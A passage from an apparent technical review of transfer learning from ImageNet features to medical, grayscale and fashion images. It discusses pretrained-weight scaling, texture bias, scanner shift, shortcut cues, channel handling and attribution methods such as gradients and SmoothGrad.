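A more direct test is to copy only some of the pretrained weights. Raghu and colleagues copied the lowest layers up to a chosen point, initialized the rest randomly, and counted the training steps needed to reach an AUROC of 0.91 on retinal photographs. Copying the first layer gave a larger speedup than any later addition. Gabor filters computed from a formula worked equally well in that layer, so its contribution did not depend on learning from photographs. A slimmer network, with pretrained weights up to Block 2 and half the usual channels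 after that, matched full transfer in speed and performance.

Training speed and final accuracy are separate benefits, however. Pretraining improved accuracy most when ResNet-50 was trained on only 5,000 retinal images. In that setting, using all the pretrained weights raised AUROC by 0.024, while using only the pretrained first layer raised it by 0.007, less than a third as much.

Gabor filters also aren't essential for reading retinal images. CBR-Small, one of the small networks, performed about as well as the large networks, even though it didn't develop these filters when trained from scratch and lost some of them when training started from ImageNet weights.

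### The scale of the starting weights

Pretrained weights differ from ordinary random weights in scale as well as pattern. To separate the two, Raghu and colleagues measured the mean and variance of the pretrained weights in each layer and drew new random weights with the same mean and variance, which kept the scale but none of the learned filters. Starting from these weights, ResNet-50 trained much faster than from ordinary random weights on both retinal images and chest X-rays, though the effect was weaker in small networks.

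The appendix to their paper gives AUROCs on the retinal task for three sizes of training set:

| Training images | Ordinary random start | Random weights with pretrained scale | Full ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| 50,000 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| 100,000 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.960 |

With 10,000 images, scale alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain (0.011 of 0.015). With 50,000 it accounts for half of a gain of only 0.004, and with 100,000 there is almost no gain. These differences are small enough that another set of training runs could change the proportions. The table also has no scale-only result for 5,000 images, where learned patterns might have mattered more. Still, comparing pretrained weights with ordinary random weights can't measure how useful photograph features are, because the difference also includes the benefit of better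 scaling.

### Two starting points, similar predictions

If useful features carry over in the early layers, good starting weights from different sources might have similar early layers. Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina compared two ResNet-50s, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on the radiology collection RadImageNet. They fine-tuned both on seven medical datasets, including breast ultrasound, knee scans, skin lesions and lymph-node tissue. The ImageNet weights gave a higher AUROC on six of the seven, although the advantage was small on some and depended partly on the training settings.

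The early layers of the networks pretrained on ImageNet and RadImageNet were no more alike than those of two networks with random weights. The ImageNet network had clear Gabor filters in its first layer, while the RadImageNet filters were fuzzier, probably because radiology images have fewer sharp edges. Fine-tuning both networks on the same dataset then made them less similar. The detailed results are for the knee scans, but *From Cats to CTs* (Juodelyte, 2024) also gives layer-by-layer comparisons for the other six datasets, where the pattern was much the same.

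But the predictions became more alike. Juodelyte and colleagues measured how often the two networks were both right or both wrong about an image. If two classifiers are each 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, they agree in this way on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images. The fine-tuned networks agreed more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. They may have learned the same cues, including misleading ones. A simpler explanation is that some images are hard for any classifier, which would produce agreement even if the networks used different features.

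The researchers also checked whether networks that kept more of their pretrained features gained more accuracy from pretraining, and found no such relationship in any layer. They conclude that the benefit may not come from reusing early features. This finding fits the scaling result but is weak evidence on its own, because it is based on seven datasets with noisy scores. On the thyroid images, for example, the AUROC varied by about 0.07 between repeated splits of the data, which is more than any plausible effect of pretraining there.

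### Texture, shape and color

A separate question is what kind of pattern the middle layers detect. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested a ResNet-50 on a picture of a cat rendered in elephant skin. People see a cat, but the network's top prediction was Indian elephant, at 63.9%, and its top three included no kind of cat. They concluded that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. The same architecture relied on shape when they trained it on ImageNet pictures repainted in other styles, so the reliance on texture isn't built into the architecture.

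If this is right, texture bias should help with images of tissue. A tumor on a slide is a pattern of crowded, irregular cells, and one small piece of it looks much like another, so a network loses little by adding up local evidence and ignoring the overall outline. Texture bias should hurt on sketches and silhouettes, which have an outline but almost no surface texture, and when the diagnosis depends on the shape of an organ.

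Recent work has weakened the original claim. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual score counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they matched the shape on 4% of the test images, the texture on 21%, and neither on about 75%. People also had trouble with these images and often disagreed about which texture they were seeing.

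Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They damaged local shape by cutting each photograph into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, and damaged texture by smoothing the surfaces but keeping the edges. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after the smoothing but only 28% after the shuffling, while people kept 98% and 76%. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape.

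By the researchers' own measures, however, the shuffling did more damage than the smoothing. It left less than a fifth of the shape signal, whereas the smoothing left about half of the texture signal. The comparison between texture and shape is therefore less reliable than the comparison between networks, which all faced the same damage. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after the shuffling, and a CLIP vision transformer kept 76%, as people did. Current backbones seem to depend much less on intact local shape than the networks in the early transfer studies did.

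The cues useful for classifying photographs are not always the ones that matter for other images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical and five satellite or aerial datasets. Smoothing away texture reduced performance most on the satellite and aerial images, and moderately on tissue and blood cells. Removing color reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, except chest X-rays, which have no color. Because these networks were not trained on ImageNet, the results show which cues help with each task, but not what features learned from photographs contain. They do suggest why those features may work better on tissue than their origin in photographs would lead us to expect. But general sensitivity to texture isn't enough, since the pathology backbones in the lymph-node benchmark far outperformed both ImageNet and DINOv3 features.

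### When a new scanner changes the features

A network that relies on color can fail on images from another hospital, even when the tissue is of the same kind. Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, trained small convolutional networks to detect tumors in lymph-node tissue from one scanner, then tested them on slides from two others. The networks were not trained on photographs, but the researchers' measure of the shift between scanners applies to any backbone.

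They took the last convolutional layer and averaged each filter's response over an image, which gives one number per filter per image. For filter i, the training images produce one distribution of these numbers, pᵢ, and the new images produce another, qᵢ. The Wasserstein distance W(pᵢ, qᵢ) is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if three training images give 1, 2 and 3 and three new images give 2, 3 and 7, the values move by 1, 1 and 4, so the distance is 2. The representation shift is the mean over all L filters:

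R = (1/L) Σᵢ W(pᵢ, qᵢ)

The simplest network was 88.0% accurate on slides from its own scanner, but only 78.4% and 51.2% accurate on slides from the two new scanners, and its representation shift was large. When the researchers varied the colors heavily during training, accuracy on the new scanners was 82.3% and 80.2%, and the shift was much smaller. Across training methods and scanners, accuracy tended to be lower when the shift was larger.

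The measure needs no labels, so a hospital could compute it on the first slides from a new scanner. But it gives every filter equal weight. A large change in a filter that the classifier does not use raises R even though it does no harm, while a small change in an important filter may barely raise R. Stacke and colleagues call the measure coarse and recommend it as a first check.

Images that strongly activated the filters suggested why color variation helped. In the larger of the two architectures, filters trained on the original slides responded to one or two colors. After training with varied colors, they ignored color and responded to shapes such as cell nuclei, which were also present in the original slides.

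### Missing information and shortcuts

A transferred classifier can fail because its features don't encode the property it needs, which calls for another backbone or fine-tuning. It can also fail because it relies on a shortcut even though the features encode the property, which calls for different training data. One way to tell these cases apart is to train a linear probe on the features, using images where the suspected shortcut doesn't predict the label. If the probe does well, the features contain the property in a usable form.

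A network can encode many concepts and still lose much of its accuracy on other kinds of image. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) compared image encoders on ImageNet and on five altered versions of it, including sketches and artistic renditions. CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures encoded many distinct concepts, but they typically lost more than half their accuracy on the altered sets. CLIP models trained on broader web data were much more robust. The robust and fragile models differed most consistently in the last layer.

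*Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on shortcuts. The researchers fine-tuned ImageNet and RadImageNet networks to find lung masses, and added a cue, such as a small text tag, to a growing share of the images that showed a mass. Both networks did well on test images with the same link between cue and disease. The researchers then reversed the link so that only the healthy images had the cue.

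On CT scans, the ImageNet network's AUROC on the reversed test fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the link between tag and mass in training grew stronger. At 0.02, the network rated almost every tagged healthy scan as more likely to show a mass than the untagged scans that had one. It could detect masses when no tag gave the answer away, so it failed because it relied on the tag. The RadImageNet network fell to 0.22, which is also worse than chance. When the cue was an invisible smoothing of the image instead of a tag, the RadImageNet network did much better, falling from 0.83 to 0.60, while the ImageNet network fell from 0.70 to 0.01.

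Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ImageNet learn to detect letters, which help to identify things like computer keyboards. They didn't test this, and their CT results count against it as a full explanation, because networks that started from random weights deteriorated about as much as those pretrained on ImageNet. So pretraining on photographs may not have caused the weakness, and pretraining on radiology images may have reduced it. RadImageNet includes CT scans but no X-rays, and pretraining on it gave no protection on X-rays when the cue was added noise.

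*Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for skin lesions. To check the dataset for bias, the study tested how well networks could classify images from different parts of the picture. Starting from pretrained weights substantially increased the bias only in VGG-16, and reduced it in Inception V3. The paper concludes that the bias comes from the skin-lesion dataset and not from natural images.

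The pretraining images can still affect which shortcuts a network picks up. *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (2024) found that networks pretrained on ImageNet were more prone to shortcuts based on fine detail than those pretrained on RadImageNet. When the researchers strengthened the fine detail in RadImageNet, networks trained on it began to use the shortcut. Networks trained on a filtered version of ImageNet were at least as robust as the original RadImageNet ones. Fine-tuning left the early layers' sensitivity to coarse and fine detail largely unchanged, so the layers that carry over best can also make a network rely on the wrong cue.

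## What happens when the images are grayscale or show clothing?

Features learned from color photographs lose little accuracy on grayscale images, even though some first-layer filters hardly respond to gray. The explanations may suffer more. On electron-microscope images, a small change to a network's ImageNet starting weights barely affected its segmentation scores but removed most of a bias in its attribution maps. On small grayscale images of clothing, features learned from photographs help a lot when labels are scarce, but the study that showed this didn't test explanations on clothing.

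### One gray channel copied into three

Copying the gray channel into three channels and normalizing with ImageNet statistics is still common. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) does this with brain scans, and *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) does it with X-rays. A short calculation shows how this affects the first layer.

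Each first-layer filter has a separate kernel (a grid of weights) for each color channel. Write w_c(u) for the weight at position u in the kernel for channel c, and g(u) for the gray value of the pixel under that position. After copying and normalization, channel c contains (g(u) − μ_c)/σ_c, where μ_c and σ_c are the ImageNet mean and standard deviation of that channel. The filter's response is

r = Σ_c Σ_u w_c(u) (g(u) − μ_c)/σ_c

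The gray value is the same in all three channels, so its three weights simply add up:

r = Σ_u k(u) g(u) + b, where k(u) = Σ_c w_c(u)/σ_c

The constant b = −Σ_c Σ_u w_c(u) μ_c/σ_c does not depend on the image. The three kernels combine into a single kernel, k. The first layer of a vision transformer is also a weighted sum of pixel values, so the same thing happens there.

How strongly a filter responds to a grayscale image depends on whether its color weights cancel. ImageNet's standard deviations are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. For example, a one-pixel filter with weights (0.5, −0.5, 0) measures red minus green, while a one-pixel filter with a weight of 1/3 on each channel measures brightness.

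- Red minus green: k = 0.5/0.229 − 0.5/0.224 ≈ −0.05
- Brightness: k = (1/3)(1/0.229 + 1/0.224 + 1/0.225) ≈ 4.4

Going from black to white therefore changes the brightness filter's response by 4.4 and the color filter's by only 0.05, about a ninetieth as much. On a color photograph, the same red-minus-green filter gives about 2.1 for pure red and −2.3 for pure green. It barely responds to gray images because they contain no difference between red and green. Filters that respond to both color and pattern still respond to gray images, but they can become redundant. For example, a detector of red edges and a detector of green edges both become detectors of gray edges and give almost the same response.

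Fine-tuning can amplify filters' faint responses to grayscale images. ResNet-50 applies batch normalization after each convolution, which rescales a filter's responses to a standard spread. A frozen backbone normally uses the spread it stored during ImageNet training, so a faint response stays faint. During full fine-tuning, the network usually calculates the spread from the new images, which can make the faint response as large as the others. But the amplified response only repeats brightness information that other filters already provide. A linear probe, which keeps the backbone frozen, probably wastes the most filter capacity.

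The same cancellation can distort an attribution map. Many maps start from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input value changes slightly. A red-minus-green filter has large gradients of opposite sign for its red and green inputs. If software divides each channel's gradient by σ_c and adds the results, they nearly cancel, correctly, because changing the gray value hardly affects the filter. But if it keeps only the largest absolute value, the pixel looks important.

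### Alternatives to copying

*A comparison of CNN architectures for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2026) replaces the first layer with a one-channel version whose weights are the average of the three pretrained kernels. This is meant to keep the features learned from ImageNet, which random weights would discard. The three standard deviations are nearly equal, so the averaged kernel has almost the same shape as k, and color filters cancel here too.

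The brightness filter's response is smaller, however. The paper normalizes the gray images with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the filter's response per unit change in gray value is (1/3)/0.5, or about 0.67, compared with 4.4 for copied channels. The later layers of the backbone were trained on responses six to seven times larger. Batch normalization can correct this mismatch during fine-tuning, but it would remain in a frozen backbone.

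Another option is to put a different version of the image in each channel. *X-ray transferable polyrepresentation learning* (2025) combines the original X-ray with a wavelet-transformed version, which separates coarse from fine detail, and a version with the bones removed. To test each channel's importance, the researchers replaced one channel at a time with the same channel from another image chosen at random. Replacing the channel without bones reduced accuracy the most.

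The paper argues against copying because it adds unnecessary parameters. That is true but hardly matters in a network like ResNet-50, where the two extra channels account for 6,272 of more than 23 million weights. The filters that produce almost no output are a better reason to look for alternatives.

### Pretraining on gray photographs

If color filters are wasted on X-rays, one remedy is to pretrain on grayscale photographs. Xie and Richmond, in *Pre-training on Grayscale ImageNet Improves Medical Image Classification*, trained the convolutional network Inception-V3 twice on ImageNet, once in color and once in grayscale. The two networks had the same architecture, except that the grayscale network had a one-channel first layer.

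Removing color made little difference on ImageNet itself, where the gray network classified 73.2% of the photographs correctly and the color network 73.7%. Color helped with some classes, such as ice cream, which the gray network sometimes labeled as chocolate sauce. The gray network did better on others, including piers, which the color network often labeled as suspension bridges.

Xie and Richmond then fine-tuned both networks on two sets of chest X-rays. The larger set, from the NIH, has 112,120 images labeled for 14 diseases. On this set, the gray network's average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.750 for the color network. The gray network scored higher on all 14 diseases, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. Emphysema improved most, from 0.790 to 0.839.

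The second set had 3,691 X-rays from Indiana University, which the networks classified as normal or abnormal. AUROC rose from 0.712 to 0.729, but the difference was not significant. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 72.6%, which means about three more test images were classified correctly.

A gain of 0.02 on the NIH images is large for this field, but gray pretraining alone may not have produced it. The gray network took about 250,000 fine-tuning steps to converge, and the color network only about 85,000. Xie and Richmond trained each network until its validation loss stopped improving, so the difference wasn't deliberate, but one network may still have ended up better trained. They also report only one result for each network, and their significance test doesn't account for variation between training runs.

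The color baseline was also weak. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues later reached 0.790 on the same collection using a vision transformer with ordinary color ImageNet weights, compared with the gray network's 0.771. The two studies may have divided the images differently, so the comparison is rough, but architecture and training recipe seem to matter at least as much as color.

Unlike Xie and Richmond, Haynes and colleagues examined explanations, in *On the impact of greyscale imagenet pre-training for chest x-ray model transferability*. They trained three ResNet-50s on ImageNet: one on color pictures, one on gray pictures with three channels, and one on gray pictures with a single channel. On distorted photographs, the networks trained on gray pictures were more accurate than the one trained on color by 4.2% to 4.4% on average, and by as much as 10.9%.

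The researchers then transferred all three networks to detecting nodules in chest X-rays and tested them on four public datasets. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of nodules a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The gray networks scored 1% to 3% higher on average and up to 3.5% higher. The single-channel network did best.

On average, the gray networks' saliency maps also covered 5% more of the nodules that experts had marked. Their overlap score (IoU), which is the area shared by the map and the expert's mark divided by the total area they cover together, was 1.7% higher. IoU is more informative because a map can cover more of a nodule just by being larger.

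Accuracy and localization both improved slightly, so it's hard to say what improved the maps. Gray features may improve them directly, or any change that makes a network better at finding nodules may do so. Agreement with expert marks also measures plausibility, so it doesn't show that the gray networks' maps were more faithful.

It is odd that the single-channel network did better than the three-channel gray one. If the three channels are copies, their kernels are equivalent to a single kernel, as shown above, so the two networks can compute exactly the same functions. The difference must come from training, perhaps from the scale of the starting weights, or from chance.

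Pretraining on grayscale images makes sense for X-rays, which have no color. It would be hard to justify for stained tissue, since Burgert and colleagues found that removing color hurt performance on most of their medical datasets.

### When the channels hold different slices

An electron microscope can record a block of tissue as a stack of thin grayscale slices. To outline the structures in one slice with a neural network, researchers often put that slice in the green channel and the slices on either side in the red and blue channels. This gives the network some information about depth and still lets it start from ImageNet weights.

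In this arrangement, the kernels no longer collapse, because each channel has different content. A filter that measured red minus green now measures the change from one slice to the next. The two neighboring slices are equally close to the middle one, and nothing about the tissue makes either more important. But ImageNet weights treat them differently, because they are in the red and blue channels, and red and blue differ in photographs.

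In *Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation*, Molnár, Szabó and Horváth (2025) tested whether this difference persists after fine-tuning. They used two datasets of brain tissue, SNEMI and Lucchi, and one of X-ray CT scans of glass-fiber-reinforced plastic, GF-PA66. For each trained network, they computed gradient maps and collected the values for each slice into a distribution. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the distributions for the two outer slices, the same distance that Stacke and colleagues used to compare scanners. A distance of zero means that the two outer slices have identical distributions.

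The experiment compared a simple fix, copying the pretrained green kernel into all three channels before fine-tuning, with ordinary ImageNet weights and random weights. The table gives the distance between the two outer slices.

| Dataset | ImageNet weights | Random weights | Green kernel in all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNEMI | 30.6 | 9.6 | 0.28 |
| Lucchi | 15.5 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| GF-PA66 | 41.4 | 6.0 | 0.38 |

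The networks' maps were far more lopsided with ImageNet weights than with the green kernel. The pattern was similar across three segmentation architectures and three sizes of ResNet. Random weights also produced some imbalance, so pretraining isn't the only cause.

The segmentation scores hardly changed. On SNEMI, the Dice score, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.936 with ImageNet weights, 0.935 with the green kernel and 0.928 with random weights. The green kernel's imbalance was about a hundredth of that with ImageNet weights, but accuracy alone would give no reason to prefer it.

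However, Dice is not a very sensitive measure here. The precision, recall and accuracy that Molnár and colleagues report imply that around 81% of the pixels belong to the structures the network has to outline. A program that labeled every pixel as part of these structures would score about 0.89. The networks could therefore differ more at the boundaries between cells than their Dice scores suggest.

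Molnár and colleagues recommend the green kernel, but they also tried several other fixes on SNEMI. Using the red kernel in all channels gave a distance of 0.15, averaging the three kernels gave 0.05, and using the blue kernel gave 0.04. Green was the worst of the fixes on their main measure, though all the distances were tiny compared with 30.6.

The size of the improvement also depends on the explanation method. With Grad-CAM++, which builds its map from the responses of a late layer, the green kernel reduced the imbalance from 183 to 23. With occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes, the kernel reduced the imbalance only from 22 to 10. Random weights did slightly better, at 8.5. Occlusion tests more directly what the network uses, so the hundredfold improvement in the gradient maps probably overstates how much the network changed.

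Molnár and colleagues take the imbalance as a sign that the explanations may be unreliable. But all the methods they tried found it, which suggests that the networks did rely more on one neighbor than on the other. If so, the lopsided maps were faithful, and the problem was in the model. A biologist might still wrongly conclude from such a map that the slice on one side contained more information about the cell. Different starting weights might prevent this mistake, but a better explanation method would not.

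### Small gray pictures of clothes

Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) created Fashion-MNIST as a harder replacement for the handwritten digits of MNIST, with the same format. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all grayscale and with a very low resolution of 28 × 28 pixels. The ten classes, with 7,000 images each, are T-shirt or top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots.

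Fashion-MNIST is by far the most popular dataset for classifying fashion images. *Convolutional Neural Networks and Vision Transformers for Fashion MNIST Classification* (2024), a literature review, found that about 53% of research on this task between 2020 and 2024 used it.

The pictures started as color product photographs from the online shop Zalando. Xiao and colleagues took thumbnails of 51 × 73 pixels, trimmed the empty edges, and shrank the longer side to 28 pixels by skipping rows and columns. They then sharpened each picture, centered it, inverted its brightness and converted it to gray. The inversion turned the pale background black and made dark clothes look bright. They left out white products, which would have been hard to see against the background. The clothes therefore look less like those in ImageNet photographs than one might expect, and the black background causes problems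 for some attribution methods.

The best classifier in the original paper was a support vector machine, an older method, trained directly on the pixels with no pretraining. It was 89.7% accurate on the clothing images and 97.3% accurate on MNIST's digits with the same settings, so the clothes are harder to classify.

Xiao and colleagues don't break the errors down by class. The likely confusions are between shirts, T-shirts, pullovers and coats, which have similar outlines. A collar or a row of buttons would help tell them apart, but may take up only one or two pixels, or disappear when the conversion skips rows. Trousers and bags have more distinctive outlines.

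### Backbones trained to resist small changes

The most detailed results for ImageNet features on Fashion-MNIST come from Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*. Their main question was whether adversarial training produces better features for transfer. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training images. Adversarial training first searches for the small change to each image that increases the error most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed images. In symbols, it solves

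min_θ (1/m) Σ_i max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(h_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

where h_θ is the network with weights θ, x_i is one of m training images, y_i is its label, δ_i is the change and ℓ is the error. The limit ε keeps the change small. In the version that transferred best, the Euclidean length of δ_i could be at most 3. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, this changes each number by about two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

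Utrera and colleagues compared four ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and three adversarially. They then transferred each model to six datasets using ordinary training. Three of the datasets are grayscale: Fashion-MNIST, MNIST and KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. The team enlarged the small images and, in the main experiments, fine-tuned only the last three convolutional blocks and the classifier. They repeated each run with up to 1,600 training images 20 times.

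The table gives test accuracy for the ordinary backbone and for the adversarially trained one with the limit of 3. For Fashion-MNIST, it also includes a ResNet-50 trained from random weights.

| Training images | Fashion-MNIST, random start | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | KMNIST, ordinary | KMNIST, adversarial | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
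| 100 | 19.9% | 66.1% | 71.8% | 34.3% | 51.8% | 68.7% | 83.8% |
| 400 | 35.2% | 78.8% | 82.1% | 52.5% | 71.7% | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| 1,600 | 78.1% | 85.4% | 87.6% | 74.1% | 85.0% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| 6,400 | 87.4% | 89.6% | 90.7% | 86.7% | 93.6% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| 60,000 | 94.0% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

Even the ordinary photograph features helped a lot with clothing when few labels were available. With 100 training images, about ten per class, they reached 66.1% accuracy, while a network trained from random weights reached 19.9%. With 6,400 images, the pretrained network about matched the support vector machine trained on all 60,000. On the full dataset, pretraining added only half a percentage point, and that figure comes from a single run.

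Adversarial training helped most in the same conditions. Its advantage on Fashion-MNIST was 5.7 points with 100 images and 0.2 points with 60,000. The gains on handwriting with 100 images were larger, at 17.5 points on KMNIST and 15.1 on MNIST.

On all six datasets, fine-tuning one or three blocks of the adversarial backbone along with the final classifier gave better results than keeping the backbone frozen and training only the classifier. Fine-tuning one or three blocks was also better than fine-tuning nine.

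These results contradict the rule that networks that are more accurate on ImageNet transfer better. The ordinary backbone was 76.1% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 57.9% for the adversarial one in the table. Another adversarial backbone was only 47.9% accurate on ImageNet but had the highest score on Fashion-MNIST with 100 images, at 72.7%. The strong correlation that Kornblith and colleagues found for ordinary networks on photographs doesn't extend to adversarially trained networks on small gray pictures.

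Utrera and colleagues think adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. On ImageNet photographs repainted in other styles, which keep the shapes but change the textures, the adversarially trained network was 20.1% accurate and the ordinary one 11.4%. The adversarially trained network also transferred better to Caltech101 object photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels (83.7% against 79.1%). The researchers give no scores for the full-size photographs, so the gap may not be due to the low resolution. Still, their explanation fits Fashion-MNIST and the handwriting datasets, whose images have clear outlines and little fine detail.

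### Which training images mattered

Utrera and colleagues also studied explanations based on training images instead of pixels. An influence function estimates how much a prediction would change if one training image counted slightly more during training. The formula is −g₁H⁻¹g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the error for the training image and the test image, and H describes the curvature of the training error around the final weights. The gradients describe how each image would change the weights. The training image with the most influence can serve as an explanation by example.

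The most influential training image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the adversarial network and 55.1% for the ordinary network. For one test picture of a blue car, the adversarial network's most influential image was a similar blue car, while the ordinary network's was a red truck. At least three of the five most influential images had the right label in 77.3% of cases for the adversarial network and 53.8% for the ordinary network.

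The two networks differed much less in accuracy, at 87.6% against 83.8%, so better accuracy alone can't easily explain why the influential images matched so much more often. If explanations by example are good when people recognize the resemblance, adversarial pretraining improved the explanations more than the predictions.

But an example with a matching label is plausible without necessarily being faithful. A red truck might have been the training image that affected the prediction most. To check, the researchers would have had to remove the influential images, retrain the network and see whether its predictions changed as expected from the formula. They also ran this analysis only on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, so it is unknown whether the influential images for a Fashion-MNIST shirt would be other shirts.

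### Color photographs of clothes

Shops mostly use clothing photographs for search, so research on color images concentrates on retrieval. A customer provides a picture or a short description, and the system returns the products with the most similar features. *Training and challenging models for text-guided fashion image retrieval* (2022) lists Street-to-Shop, DeepFashion and DeepFashion2 among the early datasets for this task. The paper studies searches that combine a picture with text, and its baseline adds together CLIP's feature vectors for the two.

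*LookBench* (2026) compares current backbones on studio and street photographs. The table gives the percentage of searches on real photographs in which the first result was correct by a fine-grained standard. The last three models are specialized for fashion.

| Model | Studio | Street |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 45.3% | 22.4% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 54.7% | 37.4% |
| SigLIP2 B/16 | 62.8% | 51.9% |
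| Marqo-FashionSigLIP | 66.2% | 55.2% |
| Marqo-FashionCLIP | 66.4% | 56.9% |
| GR-Pro | 69.1% | 62.4% |

Every model did worse on the street photographs. CLIP lost half its score, while GR-Pro lost about a tenth. Street photographs can have cluttered backgrounds, uneven light and clothes partly hidden by a bag or an arm, so even ordinary color photographs of clothes can involve a considerable domain shift.

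Specialized training clearly helps, but it is hard to say how much because general models' scores vary so widely. On street photographs, Marqo-FashionCLIP scored more than twice as high as CLIP, but only about five points higher than SigLIP2, a newer general image-text model. SigLIP2 also received larger images (384 × 384 pixels, compared with 224 × 224), which may have helped with small details. Model size did not make up for a lack of suitable training, since the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 did no better overall than the much smaller version in the table.

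DINOv3's low retrieval scores don't rule out useful features for clothes, just as CLIP's zero-shot score on MNIST didn't rule out useful features for digits. Retrieval compares features directly, without a trained classifier, so differences in pose or background can dominate the comparison. A linear probe could learn to ignore those differences.

*ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) attributes the weakness of general image-text models to training that doesn't capture the fine distinctions fashion searches depend on, such as neckline, fabric texture or styling details. This resembles the problem with ImageNet and car models, where the pretraining labels were too broad for the new task. The developers say their own model, a version of SigLIP2 fine-tuned on fashion data, leads or ties on every measure in their tests. They chose the tests and built one of the benchmarks themselves, so that claim needs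 independent confirmation.

*Captions Are Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) uses FashionCLIP to tag products for clients in the clothing industry. FashionCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on data from the fashion retailer Farfetch.

None of these clothing studies measured the quality of an explanation, either on Fashion-MNIST or on color photographs. The usual localization score would be of little use on Fashion-MNIST because the garment is the only thing in the picture, so almost any map that avoids the black background would score well. A better test would be whether the map highlights the collar when the classifier predicts "shirt" rather than "T-shirt". Someone would have to mark the collars first, and many may not be visible at 28 × 28 pixels.

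## How are explanations computed from transferred features, and where can they go wrong?

An attribution map that looks odd on an X-ray may result from a problem in the pretrained features, the classifier, the explanation method or the words people use to describe the features. These problems can produce similar maps but require different fixes. For example, a better explanation method can't restore a detail that the backbone discarded, and new training data can't correct an explanation method that hides black pixels.

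The methods below all explain z(x), the score the network gives one class on image x before it converts its scores into probabilities. For a linear probe, z(x) = w·f(x) + b, where w holds the probe's weights for that class. The methods differ in how much of the network they use.

| Method | What it reads |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | Every layer, at the original image |
| SmoothGrad | Every layer, at noisy copies of the image |
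| Integrated Gradients | Every layer, at steps between a blank image and the original |
| Grad-CAM | The last convolutional layer and whatever follows it |
| Occlusion and LIME | Only the output, for altered images |
| SHAP | The output or the gradients, depending on the version |

### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

An input gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

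z(x) ≈ g·x + constant, where g = ∂z/∂x at x₀

One backward pass through the network gives g, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. For a grayscale image, the map is the absolute value of g at each pixel. For a color image, Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value among the three channels at each pixel. Using the largest value can mislead when the channels are copies of one gray image.

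Gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved gradually from one photograph to another that looked identical. The network classified every step correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Their method averages the gradients of n noisy copies:

M(x) = (1/n) Σ_j g(x + ε_j)

Each ε_j is random Gaussian noise. Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked well, and adding copies beyond 50 made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, so they showed that smoothing makes maps look better but not that it makes them more faithful. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a noisy map might matter to the network.

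The noise that SmoothGrad adds to copies of an image can push pixels outside the valid brightness range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that this effect causes up to 12.6% of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad's maps. Images with black backgrounds are probably affected more, because a fully black pixel falls below the valid range in half of the copies. If software adds separate noise to each of the three channels of a grayscale X-ray, the image also gets colored speckle, which activates color filters that barely responded before. Adding the noise before copying the single gray channel into three would avoid this.

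### Integrated Gradients

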